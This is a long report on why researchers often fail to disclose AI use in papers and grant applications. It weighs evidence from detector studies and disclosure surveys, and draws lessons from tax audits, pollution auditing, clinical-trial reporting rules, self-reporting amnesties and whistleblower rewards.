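Most journals let authors use AI if they disclose it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI-generated text, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy on it. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* reports that 96 of 100 neurology journals require it.

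*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports that authors are usually required to disclose AI-generated text but not AI copy-editing. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2025) asks for a little more in abstracts for its meetings. Its guidelines ask authors to describe any AI used in the study itself in the methods section and to disclose AI-written text in a sentence at the end.

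A journal can retract a paper over undisclosed AI use. Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing* describes an article in an Elsevier journal that began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic." The journal retracted it for suspected undisclosed AI use and for duplicated text and images. The risk of retraction for undisclosed AI use is much smaller for authors who delete such obvious chatbot text.

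For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, told authors to disclose any use of a language model. For 2027, its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use in every paper. Authors must report AI that proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, helped with proofs, implemented methods or interpreted results. Disclosure is only recommended for drafting text, editing code or brainstorming. The two lists overlap, since an author whose AI wrote the code for a new method could call this "implementing methods", which must be disclosed, or "creating software code", for which disclosure is only recommended.

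Authors are responsible for any substantial falsehood or plagiarism an AI system introduces, and ICLR may reject the paper without review. The policy specifies no penalty for leaving a task out of the statement. ICLR is stricter with reviewers. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use AI to hand over their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model.

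NIH bans grant applications that AI "substantially developed," but its *Apply Responsibly* (2025) allows limited AI help that reduces paperwork. NIH acted partly because some investigators had used AI to submit more than 40 applications in one round. It now accepts at most six applications per investigator per year. Only 1.3 percent of applicants submitted more than six in 2024.

NIH's sanctions are much heavier than ICLR's. If NIH detects AI after awarding a grant, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which handles misconduct, and at the same time refuse to cover costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. In May 2026 NIH advised applicants to describe clearly how they had used AI. But an applicant who reports that AI drafted the research plan gives NIH a reason to refuse the application, so in the hide-or-tell model this applicant's payoff from honesty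 is close to zero.

### How far disclosure lags behind use

Researchers estimate AI use either by scoring each text with a detector or by counting words across a large group of texts, which can show how the writing has changed without singling out any author. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 words that language models tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate". In 2025, these words appeared in engineering abstracts about twice as often as the pre-2023 trend implied. Four equally formal words that models don't favor became less common, so a general drift toward formal prose can't explain the rise.

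AACR ran an AI-text detector on manuscripts submitted to its ten journals. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, report that it flagged 23 percent of 11,959 abstracts from 2024, but only 10 percent of methods sections. In 18,467 manuscripts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it flagged 0.22 percent of abstracts. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, cites an AACR analysis reported by *Science* in which the detector flagged 36 percent of abstracts, while 9 percent of authors disclosed AI use. Nair dates the sample to early 2024, but 36 percent seems too high for that period given the 23 percent for the full year, so the manuscripts may be more recent.

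Other teams have studied medical journals. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran a commercial detector on articles in *JAMA Network Open* and searched the acknowledgments for disclosures. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) compared disclosures at 49 BMJ Group journals with surveys of researchers, without using a detector.

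| Papers | Estimated AI use | Known errors | Disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,177 submissions to AACR journals (Nair) | 36% of abstracts flagged | 0.22% of older abstracts wrongly flagged in AACR's test | 9% |
| 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*, January 2022 to March 2025 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | 2.7% flagged overall, 11.3% in the last month | Up to 2.2% flagged per month before ChatGPT; 9 of 15 disclosed users not flagged | 0.2% overall; 3.1% of flagged articles |
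| 75,172 papers published since 2023 (He and Bu) | About 17% in early 2025 | Group estimate, so no error rate for single papers | 0.1% overall; 0.43% in early 2025 |
| 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals in 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | 50–76% of researchers in surveys | The surveys concern research in general, not these papers | 5.7% |

He and Bu's figures for early 2025 amount to one disclosure for every forty papers with signs of AI use. The true rate of rule-breaking is probably lower than this suggests, because their method can't distinguish polishing from ghostwriting, and many journals exempt polishing from disclosure. They also looked only at the methods and acknowledgments of published papers, while some authors disclose in a cover letter or on a submission form.

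Some disclosures probably never reach readers. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1 percent of manuscripts submitted to *JAMA Network Open*. That is about twenty times the share of the journal's published articles in which Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure. The two studies cover different periods, and Wolfrath and colleagues counted only help with writing, but those differences seem too small to explain the whole gap.

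More recent figures also look less extreme than forty to one. Richard She of Nanyang Technological University found that 12.4 percent of the 2025 biomedical papers he sampled contained a passage that a detector classified as AI-written, according to NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026). *Lexical Diffusion* reports disclosures in 4.4 percent of the articles in one ophthalmology journal from January 2024 to May 2026. The two figures cover different papers, so their ratio gives only a rough idea of the gap.

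Detectors also undercount AI use, because they miss some AI-written text and can't detect uses that leave no trace in the prose.

A journal's AI policy seems to make little difference by itself. Two thirds of the 76 disclosures that He and Bu found were in journals with AI policies, but about 70 percent of all the journals had one. How a publisher asks may matter more. Cokyasar found disclosures of AI writing help in 3.7 percent of engineering articles from 2025, and four in five of these came from a single publisher. That publisher probably puts the question where authors can't overlook it and prints the answer, since its authors are unlikely to be that much more honest than others.

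Some nondisclosure is deliberate. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers. Of the mid-career respondents, 17 percent said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47 percent said they had not but would be willing to.

### Computer scientists disclose more, but mostly polishing

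Disclosure is far more common in computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64 percent of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, 40 percent of 3,216 accepted papers had one. They did not estimate how many authors had used AI, so these counts don't show how many authors who made no statement were hiding it.

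The statements contained little about research. At ICLR, 96.5 percent mentioned editing the paper, 16 percent mentioned code, and only 2 percent mentioned generating synthetic data. By contrast, the 109 computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought disclosure was most necessary when AI had generated data, developed theories or proposed hypotheses, and rarely necessary for editing. Authors may have used AI mostly for editing, or editing may be the use they felt comfortable admitting.

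Ninety-five ICLR submissions that did not share authors contained an identical three-paragraph statement saying that a language model had been used only to improve the writing. Mohapatra and Pruthi ran the statement through a detector, which classified it as AI-generated.

They recommended listing tasks by importance and giving authors a template, and ICLR's 2027 template is nearly identical to theirs. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* examines the statements in 160 submissions under the new rules. In 61, AI had helped only with things like writing, figures or literature searches. Its help extended to code in another 37, and to advice on ideas or analysis in 37 more. In 24, AI had done some of the research largely on its own, such as running experiments. The remaining paper used AI only as part of its method.

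So about 60 percent of these authors reported something beyond help with the text. That looks like a large change from the previous year, when only 16 percent of statements mentioned code, the most commonly disclosed task after editing. Part of the change must be due to AI becoming much better at research in the meantime. Many statements are still evasive. Some authors wrote only that AI had helped with "research development", and most authors whose AI had done substantial research said it had "assisted".

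### What admitting AI use costs

In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments in which people judged professors, analysts, investment funds and others who either disclosed using AI or did not. Disclosure consistently lowered trust, even when it was compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. As in the hide-or-tell model, authors must therefore choose between losing some trust by disclosing AI use and risking a greater loss by hiding it.

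Those experiments did not test peer review, but the 2026 experiment on AI reviewers came closer. It used 150 real ICLR submissions and varied only the statement about AI use, in up to nine versions. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews, with ratings from 0 to 10.

| What the statement admitted | Change in average rating, compared with "no AI" |
|---|---|
| Polishing text, writing code, or help with research | Between −0.07 and +0.13; no significant change for any reviewer |
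| An AI agent planned and ran the experiments and drafted the paper, with authors reviewing each step | Significantly lower for three of the six reviewers, by up to 0.48 |
| AI did all the work | Lower for all six reviewers, by 0.22 to 4.12 |

Losing half a point can be enough to get a paper rejected. The team simulated a conference that accepts the top 27 percent of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. For reviewers with a significant penalty, disclosing the AI agent caused 8 to 18 percent of the accepted papers to be rejected, beyond those that a second review would have rejected anyway. For one reviewer, that figure rose to 77 percent when ratings could take fractional values, because many papers were just above the cutoff.

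The experiment used only one wording for each level of AI use. Among the statements that disclosed AI use, only the one saying AI had done everything did not say the authors took responsibility. That might explain part of the drop, since a reviewer could reasonably worry about a paper that nobody vouches for.

Human reviewers may react differently, and apparently nobody has tested whether the disclosure statement alone changes their ratings. In one experiment that the team cites, machine-learning experts read abstracts written by people, by AI, or by people with AI editing. Experts who were told how each abstract was written rated all three kinds higher than those who had to guess did. If reviewers already suspect AI everywhere, a frank statement could reassure them. But Evanko and Di Natale found that AACR's editors rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text more often before review, though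 that could reflect weaker papers rather than prejudice.

Better evidence may come soon after December 9, 2026, when ICLR is due to announce its decisions. It will then release all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Researchers could check whether papers that disclose using AI agents did worse than similar papers that don't, although papers written with agents may also differ in quality.

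### Silence without bad intent

Many authors probably don't disclose AI use because they don't think the rule covers what they did. The exemption for light editing has no clear boundary. If a chemist asks a chatbot to tighten a paragraph and it rewrites every sentence, the result could count as editing or as generated text. In Bradford's article on He and Bu's study for *The Scientist*, a critic named Glynn said publishers should drop the exemption.

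Requiring researchers to disclose every use of AI would make the rule clearer but the answers less useful. ICLR did this in 2026 and got thousands of statements about grammar. Aldawsari (2026) points out in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that a yes-or-no question has the same weakness, because it groups language help with uses that affect the interpretation of data.

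Authors also forget how they used AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote and came up with ideas, sometimes with AI. A week later, they often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially if they had mixed their work with the AI's. A research paper can take a year, so an author who writes the AI statement on deadline day without logs will probably leave things out.

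Others see AI as an ordinary tool that, like a spell checker, doesn't need to be declared. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which the reasons for not disclosing AI use included believing that the use was appropriate and that using AI had become normal. They also mention that authors who disclose AI translation may reveal to an anonymous reviewer that they aren't native speakers, and the reviewer may be biased against them.

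The philosopher Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, suggests that even scrupulous authors convince themselves that AI contributed less than it did. If they worked out an argument with a chatbot and later rewrote every sentence, they may remember the chatbot as only an aid. They may also judge their own use minor compared with that of someone who pastes in whatever the AI writes. Loi expects the pressure to understate AI use to be strongest for important papers, because an admission stays attached to a paper for as long as people cite it. Loi supports this with reasoning rather than data, but it fits how people usually describe their own work.

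### Do better forms help?

A form can help authors remember how they used AI and settle some doubts about what counts. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built one called DAISY, which asks authors about their AI use in research and writing and turns the answers into a disclosure statement. They based it on 11 publishers' policies, 100 recent publications and sessions with 11 academics.

In a trial of DAISY, a form for disclosing AI use, 31 authors wrote one statement without the form and one with it. The statements written with DAISY were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Authors were no less comfortable with these fuller statements, and they preferred a version they could edit.

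The trial could not show whether the statements were true, because nobody had an independent record of what the AI did. The authors also weren't risking a rejection. A form will probably improve disclosure most among people who are confused or forgetful, and very little among those who intend to hide something. If it produces standard sentences, it also makes an empty statement easier to write.

### Enforcement by detector

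NIH uses detection software on grant applications, so an applicant could lose a grant because of a detector's mistake. Suppose a funder receives 10,000 applications and AI wrote a substantial part of 1,000 of them. A detector that catches 40 percent of these, roughly the rate Wolfrath and colleagues found among authors who had disclosed AI use, flags 400. If its false positive rate on the other 9,000 is 0.22 percent, as in AACR's test, it also wrongly flags about 20. At 2.2 percent, the rate in the worst month of the *JAMA Network Open* sample, it wrongly flags about 200, and a third of all flagged applications are false positives.

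Detectors may make more mistakes with some groups of authors than with others. Cokyasar cites a 2023 study in which detectors often misclassified competent prose by people writing in a second language. AACR's low error rate suggests that newer detectors are better, but the rate could still be higher for one group than the average. Authors in countries where English isn't the main language also use AI more, so they have more to disclose, and a detector that flags them more often could be either biased or accurate.

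Even a correct result from an AI detector doesn't show whether anyone broke a rule. Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish text that AI had edited or translated from text it had written from scratch. NIH's rule depends on whether AI "substantially developed" the application, which these tools can't measure. A detector might flag an applicant who used AI to translate their own plan, and pass one who asked a chatbot for the plan and wrote it up themselves.

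Detectors are useful for tracking AI use across a whole field and for deciding which papers deserve a closer look, but they are weak evidence against an individual author. As Mohapatra and Pruthi note, disclosure may protect authors, because if a detector later flags a paper, the earlier statement is evidence of what they used AI for.

### Asking authors to explain the work

The program committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, thinks AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but each author can submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.

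Authors who hide AI's role despite a disclosure rule worry about a detector that may never catch them. STOC authors who submit something they don't understand risk embarrassment in front of colleagues, who can watch the video and read the paper. ICLR also publishes submissions under the authors' names, but only after the decisions.

The rules don't seem to have kept submissions down. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences, though there might have been even more without the rules. Nobody yet knows how well the videos distinguish authors who understand their papers from those who don't. An author could read an AI-written script. Only one author has to appear, so the video gives little evidence about whether the others understand the paper.

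An author can also study an AI's proof until they can explain it perfectly, and then the video doesn't show who had the idea. That matters more to an employer deciding whom to hire than to a reader who wants to know whether somebody vouches for the proof. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a proposal for hiring committees from a group of theory faculty. The committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

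## Which audits, penalties and rewards make reports more honest?

Journals and funders have asked about AI for only a few years, and hardly anyone has tested which ways of asking produce true answers. Tax offices, pollution regulators and drug agencies have relied on self-reports for much longer, and researchers have measured how well some of their methods work, in two cases with large randomized experiments.

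### Income that somebody else reports

In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report most of taxpayers' income to the tax office, which fills in each return and asks the taxpayer to correct it. The office learns of other income, such as earnings from self-employment, only if the taxpayer reports it.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax office thoroughly audited a random half of them, who did not know about the audit when they filed, and did not audit the rest. The audited taxpayers had failed to declare roughly 40 percent of the income that no third party reported to the tax office, but only about 0.3 percent of the income that a third party did report. Third parties reported about 95 percent of all income, so only around 2 percent of all income went undeclared.

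The next year the office sent letters to some of the employees in the sample, again chosen at random. It told some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50 percent chance of an audit. People who got a letter declared more, especially if the audit was certain, but almost all of the extra was self-reported income, because they had hidden very little of their other income.

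The experiment randomized audits and letters, but not third-party reporting. Income without a third-party report is often easy to hide, such as cash from odd jobs, and this explains part of the gap. The audits also missed some cash income, so the true evasion rate for self-reported income was probably above 40 percent. Still, the opportunity to evade seems to have mattered more than personal characteristics such as age and sex, which explained little of the evasion once Kleven and colleagues accounted for how much income each person self-reported. The US tax authority's estimates for 2014–2016 show a similar pattern, with people misreporting about 1 percent of wages and 55 percent of income that has little or no third-party reporting.

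A third-party report does much less to keep companies honest if it covers only part of what they have to declare. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied companies in Ecuador whose declared revenue was lower than other records implied. When the tax authority told them about the difference, many corrected their revenue. But for each dollar of revenue they added, they also added 96 cents of costs, which the authority couldn't check as easily, so they paid little more tax.

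A chemist might do something similar. If the firm that rented out the molecule-generating model sends the patent office a log of 300 proposed structures, the chemist can no longer deny using the model, but can claim to have spent weeks redesigning the best structure by hand. For the Danish result to apply here, the outside record would have to cover the human's work as well as the AI's, or at least show how closely the final molecule matches what the model proposed.

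The third party also needs a reason to be accurate. A Danish employer deducts wages from its taxable profit, so it would pay more tax if it understated them. An AI provider has no comparable reason to reveal what its customers did, and customers would probably prefer a provider that didn't. A company that builds its own models has no outside provider, so its statements about AI in its own research are like a self-employed plumber's earnings, which no employer reports to the tax authority.

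### Auditors whom the polluter doesn't choose

An authority without a third-party report can send an auditor, but a company that picks and pays its own auditor may get the answer it wants. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem. From 1996 it required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution control board. Auditors could lose their certification for dishonesty. But factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analyzing all the samples, so some auditors presumably made up numbers.

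In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the board in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
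2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

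Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some factories under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect a check. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. An auditor who invents a number probably wants one that passes without looking too good.

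Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms joining the new system. The improvement was incomplete, since 39 percent of the particle readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks.

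Factories with honest auditors also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, gives the drop as 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Much of the drop came from a few very dirty factories. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

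The board's enforcement record probably explains why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit. Factories cut pollution where an honest report would have led to a penalty.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began for all of these factories at the same time. The experiment also ran for only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The reform didn't lead more factories to submit audits. Under both systems, roughly 30 percent didn't submit one in a given year.

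Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, using software to assign auditors. India's national audit rules of 2025 are less clear about who chooses and pays them. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random assignment and a ban on financial ties between auditors and the projects they check. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire registered auditors themselves, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. If companies choose and pay their auditors, India could repeat the system that failed in Gujarat.

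Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy for audits of AI use if there were enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organizations can judge how much an advanced AI system contributed to research at the company that built it, and each may need months to learn how that company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors have to learn a client's business first, though these also give auditors more time to grow friendly with the people they check.

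Repeat checks are harder to copy from pollution audits. Engineers can test a chimney again ten days later, but a chemist can't have the same idea for the first time again. A second auditor could only reread the same logs and notebooks, so the laboratory would have to preserve them in a form it can't secretly edit. Two competent auditors would also have to get similar answers from the same records. Otherwise, a bonus for matching the second auditor would reward the first for guessing what the second will write. Cost is less of an obstacle, since the reform in Gujarat cost around $1,300 per factory, including what the factories spent on cutting pollution, and that is trivial compared with the value of a drug patent.

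### Fines that nobody has had to pay

US law threatens large penalties for failing to report clinical trial results, but the regulator almost never imposes them. Since 2007, federal law has required many sponsors, usually the companies or universities that start the trials, to post summary results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the trial's completion. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* says the requirement covers certain trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. It exempts the earliest drug trials and all observational studies, so most of the registry's more than 500,000 studies fall outside it.

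McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a law firm's summary, lists the penalties as a public notice, a fine of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, and the loss of federal grant money. Sponsors who still don't comply after a formal notice can face daily fines, which Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors regarding unpublished clinical trial* puts at up to $15,107. A year of fines at that rate would total about $5.5 million.

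*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 41 percent of them on time and 64 percent overall. Companies did better than universities, and sponsors that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few.

The newest official figure is a little better. The FDA (2026) found that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. How much has improved since 2019 is unclear, because the FDA used its own method and, as King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out, didn't say which period it had examined. Results are still often late, even for successful drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA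 Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that their results took, on average, more than a year to appear.

The FDA usually starts with a warning called a pre-notice. It sent 232 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2026, and eight formal notices from 2021 to April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement also lists eight formal notices, none with a fine. When campaigners petitioned the agency to start fining sponsors, it agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

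So sponsors who ignore the law have almost nothing to fear, but about 70 percent post their results. Some of them must be responding to things other than fines, such as journals, funders, hospital compliance offices or their own consciences. A comparison with British universities suggests that the legal duty itself may also increase reporting. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90 percent of these universities' due trials had no results on the US registry. Almost none of those trials were legally required to report there. Some had probably published results elsewhere, so the comparison with the US figure is loose.

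Sponsors of drug trials comply best with reporting rules when they need something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the legal requirement to do so, and for all 41 that the law covered. They posted the results of 32 of those 41 within 30 days of the drug's approval. The sample is small, and attitudes to openness were changing anyway. But when a drug is under review, the FDA is watching the company closely, and the company badly wants to sell the drug.

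Reminders also seem to work. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross wrote in *JAMA* in 2021 that the great majority of sponsors who had received a pre-notice from the FDA by then submitted their missing trial results, typically within weeks. The FDA chose whom to warn, so other sponsors might respond less often. In March 2026 it sent milder messages to a much larger group, more than 2,200 companies and researchers, about more than 3,000 trials.

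Anyone can see which trial results are overdue, but only because sponsors have to enter each trial in a public registry around the time it starts. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, uses these entries to track overdue trials and the fines the government could have charged. There is no comparable list of research projects that owe a statement about AI. A funder could create one by making a final report on AI use a condition of each new grant. It could then send reminders and withhold the last payment until the report arrives.

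That would produce more reports, but it wouldn't make them true. The compliance figures for trials count only whether sponsors posted results, and a registry doesn't show whether they left out anything unfavorable.

### Going easy on people who come forward

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. Part of an environmental fine normally reflects how serious the violation was. Under its audit policy, the EPA waives that part for a company that meets nine conditions, and cuts it by 75 percent for a company that meets all of them except having found the violation through a systematic search.

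The company must report the problem within 21 days of discovering it, and before the agency or somebody else would have found it. The company usually has 60 days to fix the problem. Repeat violations and those that did serious harm don't qualify. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, so that companies don't gain by delaying the spending and confessing later. These terms are close to what Kaplow and Shavell recommend in their theory of self-reporting.

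*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found in the ordinary way. The disclosed ones were typically minor, and more often concerned missing paperwork than emissions. Counting disclosures would therefore have made the policy look more successful than it was. The conference papers whose AI statements mostly admitted to polishing text may show the same behavior.

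In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) compared facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act that had reported their own violations with similar ones that hadn't. The self-reporters went on to comply better and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. Regulators also inspected them less afterward, and the improvement suggests that this was justified. But facilities chose whether to report, so reporting may not have caused the improvement. Managers who were already about to clean up a plant may have been more willing to report its past violations.

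*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, examined which self-reporting facilities kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities kept them more often if regulators watched them closely, and less often if they had poor compliance records. A safe harbor seems to work best when combined with inspections, which is a problem for AI because inspections of AI use barely exist.

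The EPA's approach fits problems that people can still correct. A factory that forgot to install a filter can install one and then comply with the law, but the chemist can't go back and conceive the molecule, so a late admission would still put the patent at risk. Correctable problems in AI disclosure include a journal article with no AI statement and an internal log that staff stopped updating. A publisher could promise not to retract an article or name the researchers if they came forward within a month of noticing the error.

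Pilots have an even more forgiving arrangement. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Another airline's crew had narrowly survived the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

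NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. Pilots who file within ten days also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the license. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

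People now file around 100,000 reports a year. Immunity probably accounts for many of them, because pilots who suspect that the FAA has noticed their mistake have a reason to file. *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (Tamuz, 1987) found that reports of aircraft flying too close together rose after the FAA began using computers to detect these incidents. Better detection made people more willing to confess, as the hide-or-tell model predicts. But even with this many reports, NASA warns that they can't show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

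Researchers could report mistakes about AI's role in a similar way. A neutral body might collect confidential accounts of AI systems that fabricated data, or of authors who realized too late that a model had supplied their central idea. It would need to be separate from the journals and funders that punish people, and the reports would have to be useful without names. This wouldn't help a patent office much, because the office has to decide about a particular molecule, and an anonymous report that a chemist let a model design a drug wouldn't identify which patent to refuse.

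### Paying people who know

An employee may report wrongdoing that a company won't admit. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the US government and keep a share of what the government recovers. The share is 15 to 25 percent if the Department of Justice takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. The company can owe three times the government's loss, so the share is sometimes large enough to make the informant rich.

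Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries. Informants in healthcare can often claim a reward because the government pays many of the bills. Healthcare differs from other industries in many other ways, but it isn't obvious that any of them would explain such a large gap.

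Whistleblower suits also seem to discourage other fraud. Leder-Luis, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, examined several large Medicare cases with settlements totaling about $1.9 billion. Spending of the disputed kinds fell sharply afterward compared with similar spending that the suits didn't touch, saving roughly $19 billion over five years. These were successful cases about large and easily measured payments, so a typical suit probably saves much less.

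The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, has run its own whistleblower reward program since 2011. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies for which such rewards were new with companies that already faced similar rewards under state law. Accounting fraud fell by about 12 to 22 percent in the first group relative to the second. The estimate is rough because it relies on proxies for fraud and on fraud that was later detected.

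Critics object that rewards attract weak claims, and some evidence supports this. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people. The Department of Justice declines to join most False Claims Act suits, but it must take time to review each one before deciding.

In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested whether larger rewards lower the average quality of cases by comparing suits filed where and when the financial incentives were stronger or weaker. Stronger incentives led to more suits, and the government joined a larger share of them. More of them also ended in settlements. The programs do attract cranks, but the extra suits that money brought in don't seem to have been worse than the rest. An agency can also limit the damage from prolific complainers, for example by barring them,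 without lowering the reward for everyone else.

The False Claims Act already covers some scientific dishonesty. In 2019, Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified data to win and keep federal research grants. The former Duke research analyst who reported it received more than $33 million. A postdoctoral researcher who watched a chatbot write the entire plan for an NIH grant might bring a similar claim, since the applicant may have certified that the ideas were original. The researcher would have to prove that the certification was knowingly false and that it mattered to NIH, which is difficult while nobody has defined "substantially developed by AI".

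Patents are a less natural fit because the government doesn't pay for granting them, but it does buy a lot of patented drugs. In a suit against Valeant Pharmaceuticals, a patent lawyer argued that the company had deceived the patent office and then overcharged public health programs for a drug. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed in 2023. An employee who knew that nobody at the company had conceived a bestselling drug might make a similar argument.

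The SEC's whistleblower rewards cover reports about companies that exaggerate AI's role to investors, but the penalties in these cases may be too small to qualify. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. They paid a combined $400,000, well below the $1 million threshold for a reward.

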